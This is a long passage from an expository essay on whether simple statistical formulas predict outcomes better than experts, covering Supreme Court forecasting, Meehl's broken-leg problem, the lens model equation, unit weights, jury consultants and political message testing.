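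In *What's Law Got to Do With It?*, Sherry (2004), a Vanderbilt law professor who took part in the contest, objected that the 2002 term was unusually liberal and that the coding of cases was unreliable. Two sets of coders disagreed about the area of law in 16 of the roughly 34 cases they both coded. Sherry also suspected some experts of wishful thinking. All three copyright specialists predicted that the Court would strike down a law extending copyright terms that specialists in the field thought deeply flawed, but the Court upheld it 7–2.

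Wishful thinking is a fair explanation of why experts lose, but it doesn't excuse them, since clients pay for forecasts of what will happen. Sherry admitted to getting the outcome wrong in all three of her assigned cases, while the model got all three right. She asked for another contest, which would be the best way to settle the other two complaints. But WashU's *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program* reports that the team dropped the expert panel for the 2003 term, mostly because of its cost and complexity.

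Always guessing that the Supreme Court will reverse is a simple baseline that makes both the formula and the experts look worse. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, report that the Court reversed the lower court in 63 per cent of cases over the 35 terms up to 2015. In a typical term, this guess would have done slightly better than the legal experts did in 2002. This is only a rough guide, because the reversal rate in a single term of 68 cases can easily be ten points away from the average.

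Katz and colleagues tested a random forest on about 28,000 US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each one. It predicted 70.2 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for a rule that always picked the more common outcome of the previous ten terms. In the most recent years, under Chief Justice Roberts, the forest did not consistently beat either this rule or always predicting a reversal.

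The newest comparison is *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026). Stiglitz notes that crowds of human forecasters had until then consistently predicted the Court better than algorithms. His model is far from simple. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained on fifteen years of the Court's decisions, filings and oral arguments. It correctly predicted 82 per cent of case outcomes in the term that began in October 2024, against 76 per cent for the leading human crowd. The crowd did better on individual votes, predicting 80 per cent correctly against the model's 74 per cent.

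As in 2002, the machine was ahead on outcomes and people were at least level on votes. The lead on outcomes was only four or five cases in a normal term, so a different year could easily reverse it. The crowds' earlier record is useful to weigh against the 136 studies, because it shows that interested people who pool their forecasts and find out each summer how they did can be hard to beat.

### Objections to the record

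Some of these studies put experts at a disadvantage by giving them unfamiliar tasks or artificial information, as defenders of expert judgment often say. In a 1976 study that Dawes and colleagues describe, loan officers had to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, a very different mix of firms from the one a bank usually deals with. They got 74 per cent right, against 82 per cent for a formula. But the parole interviewers and the psychologists who assessed managers were doing their usual work. Grove and Meehl also report that in most of the 136 studies the experts had all the information the formula had and more. They found no study in which the formula had more.

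This reply addresses only the cues. Many of the formulas were trained on labelled cases, whereas the experts may never have found out how their own past predictions turned out. The jury consultants made the same complaint about the 273 verdicts. The record therefore shows that experts with the usual training tend to lose to formulas, but it is weaker evidence of how well they could do with proper feedback.

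The studies also vary in quality, but a simple count gives a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one. Grove's team excluded some of the worst designs, such as comparisons in which experts could decline to predict difficult cases while the formula had to predict everyone. They also used each study's median result, so that a study with hundreds of comparisons couldn't dominate the count. Weak studies could still favor formulas, for instance if researchers who set out to embarrass clinicians chose tasks where clinicians were easy to beat. But that bias would have to be very large to produce 64 wins and 8 losses for formulas from an even contest.

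The most common reason to think the case against experts is overstated is that nearly half of the 136 studies ended in a tie. Grove and Meehl reply that a tie should count for the formula, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl also give an example where the expert was cheaper. In the 1990s, a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour could read the same test in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20. If the two were equally accurate, the clinician was the better buy. For a lawyer, a tie would be a reason to use whichever is cheaper for that case, counting the cost of the labelled jurors that a new formula needs.

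Some experts accept the evidence about other experts but make an exception for themselves, which Grove and Meehl question. If 20 studies each test five clinicians, and only one or two of the hundred beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be among them is claiming to be in the top 1 or 2 per cent. Only a record of the clinician's past predictions can show whether that is true.

A more philosophical objection is that statistics describe groups, while a doctor or lawyer deals with one particular person. Grove and Meehl answer with an example. A dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and offers a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with one bullet and the other with five bullets. No group is involved, but the choice of gun still matters. A lawyer with three peremptory strikes is in a similar position, though much less is at stake.

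### The broken leg

Experts should sometimes overrule a formula, and Meehl gave the best-known example. A sociologist's formula puts the chance of Professor X going to the cinema on Friday at 84 per cent. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stay at 84 per cent. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data used to build it.

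Grove and Meehl take seriously the objection that an expert may know a decisive fact the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. Each such fact is rare, but there are many kinds, so together they might affect a fair number of cases. However, experts seem to see such exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula is right about 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert who knows its predictions overrules it on 20. If the expert is right on 12 of those 20, the expert's total is 70 − 8 + 12, or 74. If the expert is right on only 8, the total is 66. The two agree on the other 80 cases, so the expert does worse overall only by being wrong on most of the 20. In many studies, experts with at least as much information as the formula did no better than it, so they can't have been right more often than wrong when they departed from it.

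The professor's hip cast is unusual evidence because anyone can see it and nobody doubts that it keeps people at home. A juror's crossed arms or unfriendly tone is much harder to read, and its connection with the verdict is a guess. In jury selection, the clearest broken-leg cases also tend to be removed before a consultant's advice matters. For example, if a juror's brother works for the defendant, the judge will probably remove the juror for cause.

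Robyn Dawes tested the broken-leg objection, that experts can spot important facts a formula leaves out, while serving on the University of Oregon committee that admitted graduate students in psychology. He had found that a formula could have screened out 55 per cent of the applicants without losing anyone the committee went on to accept, and the department adopted the screen. Dawes then secretly passed on to his colleagues any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. Each had a counterpart above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

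Showing experts the formula's answer and letting them try to improve on it also doesn't seem to help much. In one experiment, researchers told people that a simple rule about team standings picked the winner of a baseball award 70 per cent of the time, then asked them to pick winners. Always following the rule would have given 14 right answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. Dawes and colleagues note that researchers had tested this approach in only a few settings.

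Grove and Meehl suggest that an expert might beat a formula by following it nearly all the time and overruling it only for something as plain as a hip cast. Experts sometimes disagree with a formula because of a real "broken leg", a decisive fact the formula leaves out, but sometimes only because they have weighed the same facts inconsistently. The inconsistent judgments could be common enough to hide a real benefit from catching broken legs. Grove and Meehl thought this strategy important to study, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it.

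### When intuition deserves trust

Medicine has some exceptions to the usual result that formulas beat experts. In one intensive care unit, a specialist beat a standard scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had examined the patient and taken a history as well as seeing the laboratory results, and this extra information may explain the difference. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. An expert's lead can be temporary if it comes from information that someone can record and add to the formula.

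Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in a 2009 article on when to trust it. The situation must contain patterns that reliably signal what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

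Parole interviewers get poor feedback on their judgments. They may learn only months later, if at all, that someone they recommended has reoffended, and they never see how a prisoner they turned down would have behaved. Jury consultants are in much the same position, and many of their cases settle without a verdict.

Mock trials are better for learning, because the consultant can predict each participant's verdict and check the prediction the same day. A consultant who did this for hundreds of mock jurors could plausibly develop skill, at least for the kinds of case involved. It is less certain that there are regular patterns to learn, since the attitudes that predict a verdict seem to change from case to case.

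### Testing whether an expert adds anything

An expert can be less accurate than a formula overall and still know something that the formula leaves out. This could matter in cases like the two Michigan affirmative action cases of 2003. The Supreme Court model made the same forecast for O'Connor's votes on the law school and undergraduate programmes, because the two cases had the same values on all six cues. She voted to uphold one programme and strike down the other, and only someone who looked beyond those cues could have predicted the difference.

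The test by Alur and colleagues, which compares an expert with a model inside groups of cases that look alike to the model, makes this idea precise. Let $X$ be the cues and $Y$ the outcome, and choose a class of models, for example all small decision trees. A group of cases $S$ is indistinguishable to the class if, for every model $f$ in it,

$$|\text{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. In words, inside the group no model's predictions go up and down with the outcome to any useful extent. The analyst then calculates the covariance between the expert's predictions $\hat{Y}$ and the outcomes inside each such group. Where it is clearly different from zero, the analyst can predict the outcome from the expert's opinion. Alur and colleagues prove that this lowers the average squared error by at least $4\,\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Y)^2$ compared with the best model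 in the class, apart from an allowance of $2\alpha$.

For the invented consultant who got 70 of 100 look-alike jurors right, the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.10. Four times its square is 0.04, which equals the drop in Brier score.

The X-ray result is an example of such a gain with real experts. Eight algorithms all classified 148 patients as having a collapsed lung, and the published rates imply that 106 of them, or 72 per cent, did. One radiologist called 35 of these patients healthy, and 18 of the 35 were. A "healthy" reading from this radiologist therefore lowered the chance of a collapsed lung from 72 per cent to 49. That reading is useful, but it doesn't make the radiologist a better replacement for the algorithms, since the radiologist was right about 107 of the 148 patients and the algorithms about 106. The study also defined the truth as the majority vote of five other radiologists,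 so some of what the test detected may be habits that radiologists share.

Alur and colleagues also applied the test to a task that is more like judging jurors. People looked at a photograph of a group that had just played an "escape room", a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether the group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of the photos, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72 per cent of the time, and the best group of human judges 67 per cent. But in every set of photos that the model couldn't tell apart, the human guesses were still somewhat related to the result, so people were picking up something in the photos that the 33 features missed.

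The January jury study allows a crude version of the test. The random forest was wrong about 19 per cent of the jurors on whom the consultants agreed with it, and 16 per cent of those on whom they disagreed. A lawyer who already had the forest's prediction would therefore have learned nothing from hearing that the consultants disagreed with it. This result is rough because there were only 25 disagreements, and a proper test would also need the forest's probabilities.

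## Why do simple formulas predict people so well?

Formulas have matched or beaten experts on patients, parolees, job candidates and Supreme Court cases, so the cause is unlikely to be a weakness of any one profession. There are several compatible explanations. Experts combine cues inconsistently. The exact weights in a formula matter much less than most people expect, and crude rules have an advantage when samples are small. People are also so hard to predict that even an excellent method can't do much better than a mediocre one. Researchers can measure some of these effects separately with an equation from the 1960s.

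### Splitting an expert's accuracy into parts

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A consultant can't see a juror's verdict in advance, only a set of cues that are related to it. Researchers who use this idea fit two regressions to the same cues. One predicts the actual verdicts. The other predicts the consultant's own ratings, which makes it a model of the judge, a formula that imitates the expert. The lens model equation, in the form Tucker gave it in 1964, links the two:

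$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues.
- $R_s$ is how well a linear formula predicts the expert's own judgments from the cues.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
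- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert picks up something real that a linear formula misses.

Suppose a consultant rates how strongly each juror leans towards the plaintiff, with $G$ = 0.9, $R_e$ = 0.6, $R_s$ = 0.7 and $C$ = 0. The ratings correlate with the verdicts at 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.378. The model of the judge applies the consultant's own weights the same way for every juror, which sets $R_s$ to 1 and raises the correlation to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The best linear rule also uses the right weights, which sets $G$ to 1 and raises it to 0.60. The consultant's slightly wrong weights therefore lower the correlation by 0.06, and applying them inconsistently lowers it by another 0.16.

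A copy of the consultant can be more accurate than the consultant because a regression over many judgments averages out most of the consultant's random errors, which can only hurt accuracy. But the copy also loses any real insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum. With the numbers above, $C$ would have to be about 0.28 for the consultant to match the copy's accuracy.

### Does consistency explain the gap?

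Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their own ratings. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg fitted the formulas without using the patients' diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the formula still predicted better 72 per cent of the time.

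The average gain was small, though, from a correlation of 0.28 to one of 0.31. Goldberg's figures for the typical psychologist ($G$ = 0.68, $R_e$ = 0.46, $R_s$ = 0.77 and $C$ = 0.08) show why. Departing from their own weights lowered the psychologists' correlation by about 0.07, but some of the departures were sensible and recovered about 0.05 of that. Calling $R_s$ "consistency", as researchers often do, is therefore a little misleading, because a perfectly steady expert with a complicated rule would also have an $R_s$ below 1.

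Averaging experts' ratings works at least as well as modelling them. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that mean did no better (0.33). Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to judge every patient.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks. In the 2007 version, average achievement was 0.55, and a model of the judge would have averaged 0.64. The means of $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ were all close to 0.8, and the mean of $C$ was 0.05. Most of these were laboratory tasks in which people practised over many trials, so the mean $R_e$ of 0.79 is far too high to expect when predicting verdicts or careers.

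*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges got feedback. In the remaining 52 tasks, a model of the judge improved the correlation with the outcome by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices, most of them students, and only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Correcting for measurement error raised the overall gain to 0.23 on a subset of the tasks, but a client has to work with cues and outcomes that contain those errors.

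Professionals would probably improve only modestly, at best, if they applied their own weights consistently, so inconsistency can't be the whole reason that formulas beat them.

### Weights matter less than expected

In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried something that sounds absurd. They had a computer draw 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several prediction problems, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every cue pointed in the expected direction. They also tried unit weights, the plain sum of the standardised cues. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes:

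| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
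| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Unit weights beat the judges, the models of the judges and the average random weights in every row. In the three rows about students, they also beat a regression on new cases.

The reason is that quite different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose the best formula for predicting a plaintiff verdict gives distrust of employers twice the weight of sympathy for people who sue. Now suppose someone gets this backwards and gives sympathy double weight. If the two standardised cues correlate at $r$, the correlation between the right score and the backwards one is

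$$G = \frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}$$

Any weighted sum of the cues correlates with the outcome at $R_e$ times its own correlation with the best sum, so this $G$ converts directly into accuracy. With $R_e$ = 0.6:

| Correlation between the cues | Backwards weights: $G$ | Backwards weights: accuracy | Unit weights: $G$ | Unit weights: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
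| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

When the cues are positively correlated, a juror who scores high on one usually scores high on the others, so shifting weight between them has little effect. Statisticians call this a flat maximum because accuracy barely changes near the best weights. Attitude items on a jury questionnaire probably overlap a lot once they're all coded in the same direction. When two cues conflict, as in the top row, the weights start to matter.

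The table doesn't really support Dawes's view that models of the judges do well because the judges' own weights were close to optimal. Dividing the second column of figures by the last gives the judges' $G$, which is 0.92 for the ellipses but 0.46 for the faculty ratings. The admissions committee in that row did worse than random weights even after a formula had removed its inconsistency. With a flat maximum, people lose little accuracy if they give every useful cue a reasonable weight with the right sign, but they can lose more if they ignore a good cue or rely heavily on a poor one.

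Adding up cues can work even when the true value isn't their sum. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers gave each ellipse a value of $ij + jk + ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are its scores for size, shape and greyness, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. A plain sum still reached 0.97, because a higher score on any feature always raised the value. Dawes calls such cues conditionally monotone. A juror's resemblance to the defendant isn't conditionally monotone, because it can push the verdict either way, so a sum that gives it a fixed sign will get some cases wrong.

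### Random weights against professional assessors

Yu and Kuncel tried to separate good weights from consistent ones. For their 847 management candidates, they drew random positive weights for the seven ratings in two ways. One simulated assessor used the same random weights for every candidate, and the other drew new ones each time. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The correlations with supervisors' later ratings were:

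| | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Unit weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company A, the psychologists predicted about as well as constant random weights, which beat them in 77 per cent of the simulations. At Company B, all 10,000 sets of constant weights beat the psychologists in both samples.

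Yu and Kuncel conclude that inconsistency drastically damages the psychologists' accuracy. The gap between the psychologists and constant weights is large, but inconsistency is only one possible cause. An assessor who consistently used bad weights would do just as badly. Between 23 and 30 psychologists rated the candidates in each sample, so some of the noise may also come from pooling the ratings of strict and lenient assessors.

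The simulated inconsistent assessor is a poor stand-in for a real one. One candidate's seven random weights might add up to 2.5 and another's to 1, so on an ordinary positive rating scale the first candidate would get a much higher score just because of the larger total. Real assessors may vary how much weight they give leadership, but they don't usually double the total weight. The psychologists at Company B scored about the same as this simulation, but that is weak evidence that they were as erratic.

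### Small samples favour crude rules

A regression usually has better weights than a unit-weight score if it has enough cases to learn from. How many is enough? Imagine training the same method again and again on different random samples of jurors, and looking at all its predictions for one new juror. The expected squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

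Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that the cues can't predict. Unit weights have some bias, because the true weights are rarely equal, but almost no variance, because they don't depend on the training labels. A regression has less bias but more variance, because its weights change with every sample.

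With $k$ cues and $n$ training cases, a regression's variance adds roughly $(1-R_e^2)k/n$ to its error, on a scale where the outcome has a variance of 1. The bias of unit weights adds $R_e^2(1-G^2)$. The regression therefore pulls ahead when

$$\frac{n}{k} > \frac{1-R_e^2}{R_e^2(1-G^2)}$$

With $R_e$ = 0.6 and the two uncorrelated cues from the example above ($G$ = 0.949), this comes to about 18 cases per cue. Dawes reports, from simulations by other researchers, that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before it beats unit weights on new data. If the two cues correlate at 0.5, $G$ rises to 0.982 and the regression needs about 50 cases per cue. If the cues are uncorrelated but the outcome is harder to predict, with $R_e$ = 0.4, it needs about 53. Unit weights therefore keep their advantage longest when cues correlate and people are hard to predict, conditions that fairly describe jury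 selection.

Dawes's table fits this pattern. In Goldberg's data, which had 78 patients per cue, the regression beat unit weights by 0.46 to 0.34. The studies of first-year grades had nine students per cue, and unit weights did better, by 0.60 to 0.57.

The January jury study had 273 training jurors and 29 features, or about nine jurors per feature. By Dawes's rule, a plain regression on all the features would need between 435 and 580 jurors to beat unit weights, assuming someone could guess the signs. The random forest did well anyway. A forest is flexible, but it averages many trees, which keeps its variance down. A flexible model therefore doesn't need a huge sample if something like this averaging limits its variance.

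In an extreme case from investing, the theoretically optimal weights for dividing money among 50 assets would need about 500 years of data to reliably beat equal shares (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009, cited in Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). Harford adds that finely tuned weights also suffer because the world changes while the data accumulate. Jury consultants have a similar problem, since weights learned from one lawsuit may not suit the next.

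### Jurors who would not repeat their own verdicts

Even a perfect method would get some jurors wrong. Suppose that a juror who judged the same case twice, with no memory of the first time, would give the same verdict 82 per cent of the time. (This figure is invented, since Murthy and colleagues asked for each verdict only once.) If each juror has a usual verdict and gives it with probability $q$, the two verdicts agree with probability

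$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.82$$

which makes $q$ equal to 0.9. Someone who knew every juror's usual verdict would still be right only 90 per cent of the time.

That is the highest the ceiling on accuracy could be. The same 82 per cent repeat rate would arise if 64 per cent of jurors never wavered and the other 36 per cent tossed a coin, and the best possible accuracy would then be only 82 per cent. The forest got 81.8 per cent. So even if we knew the repeat rate, the forest could be almost as accurate as possible or have eight points left to gain, depending on how the wavering is spread among jurors.

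A ceiling also hides differences in skill. If a predictor knows a share $a$ of the jurors' usual verdicts and each juror gives that verdict 90 per cent of the time, the measured accuracy is

$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a$$

On this assumption, the forest correctly predicted the usual verdict of about 90 per cent of the jurors, and the consultants did so for about 74 per cent. This 16-point difference became a 12-point difference in the scores. If the jurors gave their usual verdict less often, the scores would be even closer.

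The same effect follows from the lens model equation, because $R_e$ multiplies both the expert's score and the formula's. In the invented example, the consultant scored 0.378 and the best rule 0.60, a gap of 0.22. Halving $R_e$ to 0.3 lowers the scores to 0.19 and 0.30 and narrows the gap to 0.11, although the consultant is no more skilled. This may explain some of the ties in the meta-analysis of 136 studies.

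Unreliable ratings explain only part of the prediction error. The faculty ratings in Dawes's table had a reliability of 0.67, so no predictor could have correlated with them above $\sqrt{0.67}$, or about 0.82. The best formula reached 0.54. Much of that gap presumably came from things that were not in the application file or hadn't happened yet. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee, whose prospects may depend on the old friends he happens to meet in his first few days out of jail.

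Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) suggest estimating this "objective ignorance", a term from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, as $1 - R_e^2$. If $R_e$ is 0.6, that is 64 per cent of the variation in outcomes. It's best to treat this as an upper estimate, because a better questionnaire or a nonlinear model might explain some of that variation.

A formula with low accuracy can still predict better than experts, though people often treat the low accuracy as an argument against formulas. A dean once objected to Dawes that an admissions formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only 0.4. The admissions committee's was 0.2, and the dean said that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the remaining variation. If nobody can, the formula's 0.4 is still better than the committee's 0.2.

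### What experts still supply

Someone has to decide what to ask the jurors. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to know how to add. Harford makes the same point with a formula that Dawes tried on married couples, the frequency of sex minus the frequency of arguments. In one sample, 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. The weights are trivial, but Harford notes that a formula based on rainfall in Nigeria would not predict happiness well.

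Does the choice of cues really matter, or would useless ones cancel out? Contributors argued about this in *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, an online forum discussion. The arithmetic favours those who think it matters. If $k$ cues have an average correlation of $\bar{v}$ with the outcome and $\bar{r}$ with one another, the unit-weight score correlates with the outcome at

$$\frac{k\bar{v}}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\bar{r}}}$$

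If eight attitude items correlate 0.3 on average with jurors' judgments and 0.3 on average with each other, an equally weighted score built from them correlates 0.48 with the judgments. Adding 21 irrelevant facts about each juror, with the same weight, lowers this to 0.35, because the facts add variation to the score but no information. With the eight items alone, reversing one by mistake lowers the correlation from 0.48 to 0.44, and reversing three lowers it to 0.23.

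Goldberg's data show the benefit of choosing well. Unit weights on all 11 test scores correlated with the diagnoses at 0.34. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, close to the best possible 0.46 and above all 29 psychologists, the best of whom had 0.39. (Goldberg had developed this formula in an earlier study of the same samples, which may flatter it a little.)

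Experts also turn what they see into numbers. The pathologists in the Hodgkin's disease study evidently knew what to look for on a slide, because their nine separate ratings helped predict how long the 193 patients lived, even though their overall judgments did not.

The same study shows that consistency is not a full explanation. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that a model of the judge did no better there than the pathologists (a difference of −0.01). Making the pathologists perfectly consistent would not have improved their predictions, because their weights were poor. Finding better weights required survival times. Unit weights might have failed too, because the pathologists would have chosen the sign of each weight.

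How the cues are coded can reverse a result. The loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77 per cent of them did better than the models fitted to their own judgments, which seemed a rare failure of the method. Goldberg then noticed that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the firms correctly, while the average officer classified 44 correctly.

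A dispute over police bullets in Denver in the 1970s shows how policymakers, experts and a formula can divide the work. The police wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping people from firing back, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on those goals. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on how much each goal should count, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

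There is some evidence that people judge better when they find the cues themselves. Among the tasks with more than three cues that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, average achievement was 0.62 when judges had to identify or infer the cues and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. The January contest gave the consultants a finished questionnaire, though writing good questions is part of what they sell. A researcher could test that skill by fitting the same model to answers from two questionnaires, one written by consultants and the other by, say, law students.

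### Telling the explanations apart

If an expert loses to a model in a single contest, nearly all of these explanations could account for the loss. The expert may have been inconsistent or used poor weights, or the model may have found combinations of answers that a simple sum misses. A tie is also hard to interpret, because the expert and the model may be equally skilled, or the jurors may be so unpredictable that skill makes little difference to the result.

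More predictors would help. The step from the judge to the model of the judge measures mainly the effect of consistency. The step from there to unit weights measures how much the judge's own weights cost, and the step to a regression on new cases measures what the labels add. Taking these differences from Dawes's table gives:

| | Consistency | Unit weights instead of the judge's | Weights learned from labels |
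|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | +0.17 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | +0.06 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| Faculty ratings | +0.06 | +0.23 | −0.10 |

The judges lost in all four rows, but for different reasons. Consistency was the largest step only for the Illinois students, poor weights did most of the damage in the other two rows about students, and labels mattered most in psychiatry, where there were 861 of them. (The committee's figure for the faculty ratings comes from only 23 students, so that row is shaky.)

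The jury study didn't include the two intermediate predictors, but its published figures limit how large a role noise could have played. The three consultants agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76. Consultants who each applied a rule erratically would have made largely independent errors and couldn't have agreed so closely. If kappa is treated as a correlation, random inconsistency accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in their majority vote. Removing all of it would raise the vote's correlation with the verdicts from 0.37 to about 0.39. That is roughly one more juror predicted correctly out of 137, while the forest predicted 17 more than the vote did.

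The consultants' main problem was therefore probably a shared mistake about which answers mattered or how they combined, which information could correct. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people used cues better when told how the cues related to the outcome, but not when told only whether each judgment had been right. This favours giving consultants a summary table of earlier jurors' verdicts over having them practise with feedback after each guess.

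Murthy and colleagues could take one of the missing steps without collecting new data. They already have three consultants' calls on 137 jurors, so they could fit a small logistic regression to each consultant's calls using the 16 attitude items. That is between eight and nine jurors per item. Goldberg's smallest samples from the full set of patients had about eight patients per cue, and the models still usually beat the psychologists.

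## Can professionals predict how the public will respond?

The average response of thousands of people tends to be steadier than a single juror's judgment. A campaign can measure how much an advertisement persuades people by showing it to a random half of a large sample and comparing the two halves' opinions. Predicting these results is still difficult because most messages, reminders and web pages have small effects that differ only slightly, and professionals have to predict which effect is bigger.

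### Which political messages persuade

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested 172 written messages about 21 issues, such as border security and student debt. The messages came from real sources, including voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three of the issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions, collecting 67,215 observations. They measured a message's effect as the difference in opinion between people who read it and people who did not.

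The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict these effects. The practitioners, who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, made 22,763 predictions, and the laypeople made 63,442. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91 per cent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

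Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. Laypeople overestimated how persuasive messages were in general, while practitioners were more realistic. Once the researchers allowed for this difference, practitioners were not meaningfully better at predicting. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better than the rest. Kalla's explanation, in the Yale release, is that people who write persuasive language have fairly poor intuitions about what persuades. He advises them to test their messages in survey experiments.

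Noise in the measured effects may also have lowered everyone's scores. The experiment produced about 390 observations per message, so if the analysis used only people's final answers, chance would typically shift a measured effect by at least 0.05 standard deviations. If the true effects varied by 0.03 standard deviations, even perfect predictions of them would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.5. If they varied by 0.10, the correlation would be about 0.9. Such noise narrows the gap between good and bad forecasters but doesn't remove it, so with more than 20,000 predictions from each group, a sizeable advantage for practitioners should still have shown up.

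The figure of 0.03 comes from real campaign advertisements. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They coded each advertisement's features, such as its tone, its messenger, the emotions it tried to stir and whether it gave new facts, and used them to predict how well it worked. This is close to the simple model that the political-message study lacked, and it did poorly too. The features explained very little of the variation in how well the advertisements worked, and those that predicted success in the 2018 races for Congress and other offices did not do so in the equivalent 2020 races.

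The advertisements did differ from one another, though. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 1.2 percentage points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Suppose a campaign has five advertisements and runs the one its consultant ranks highest. If the consultant's ratings correlate with the true effects at $r$, and the effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain over picking at random is

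$$\text{gain} = 1.16\,r\,\sigma$$

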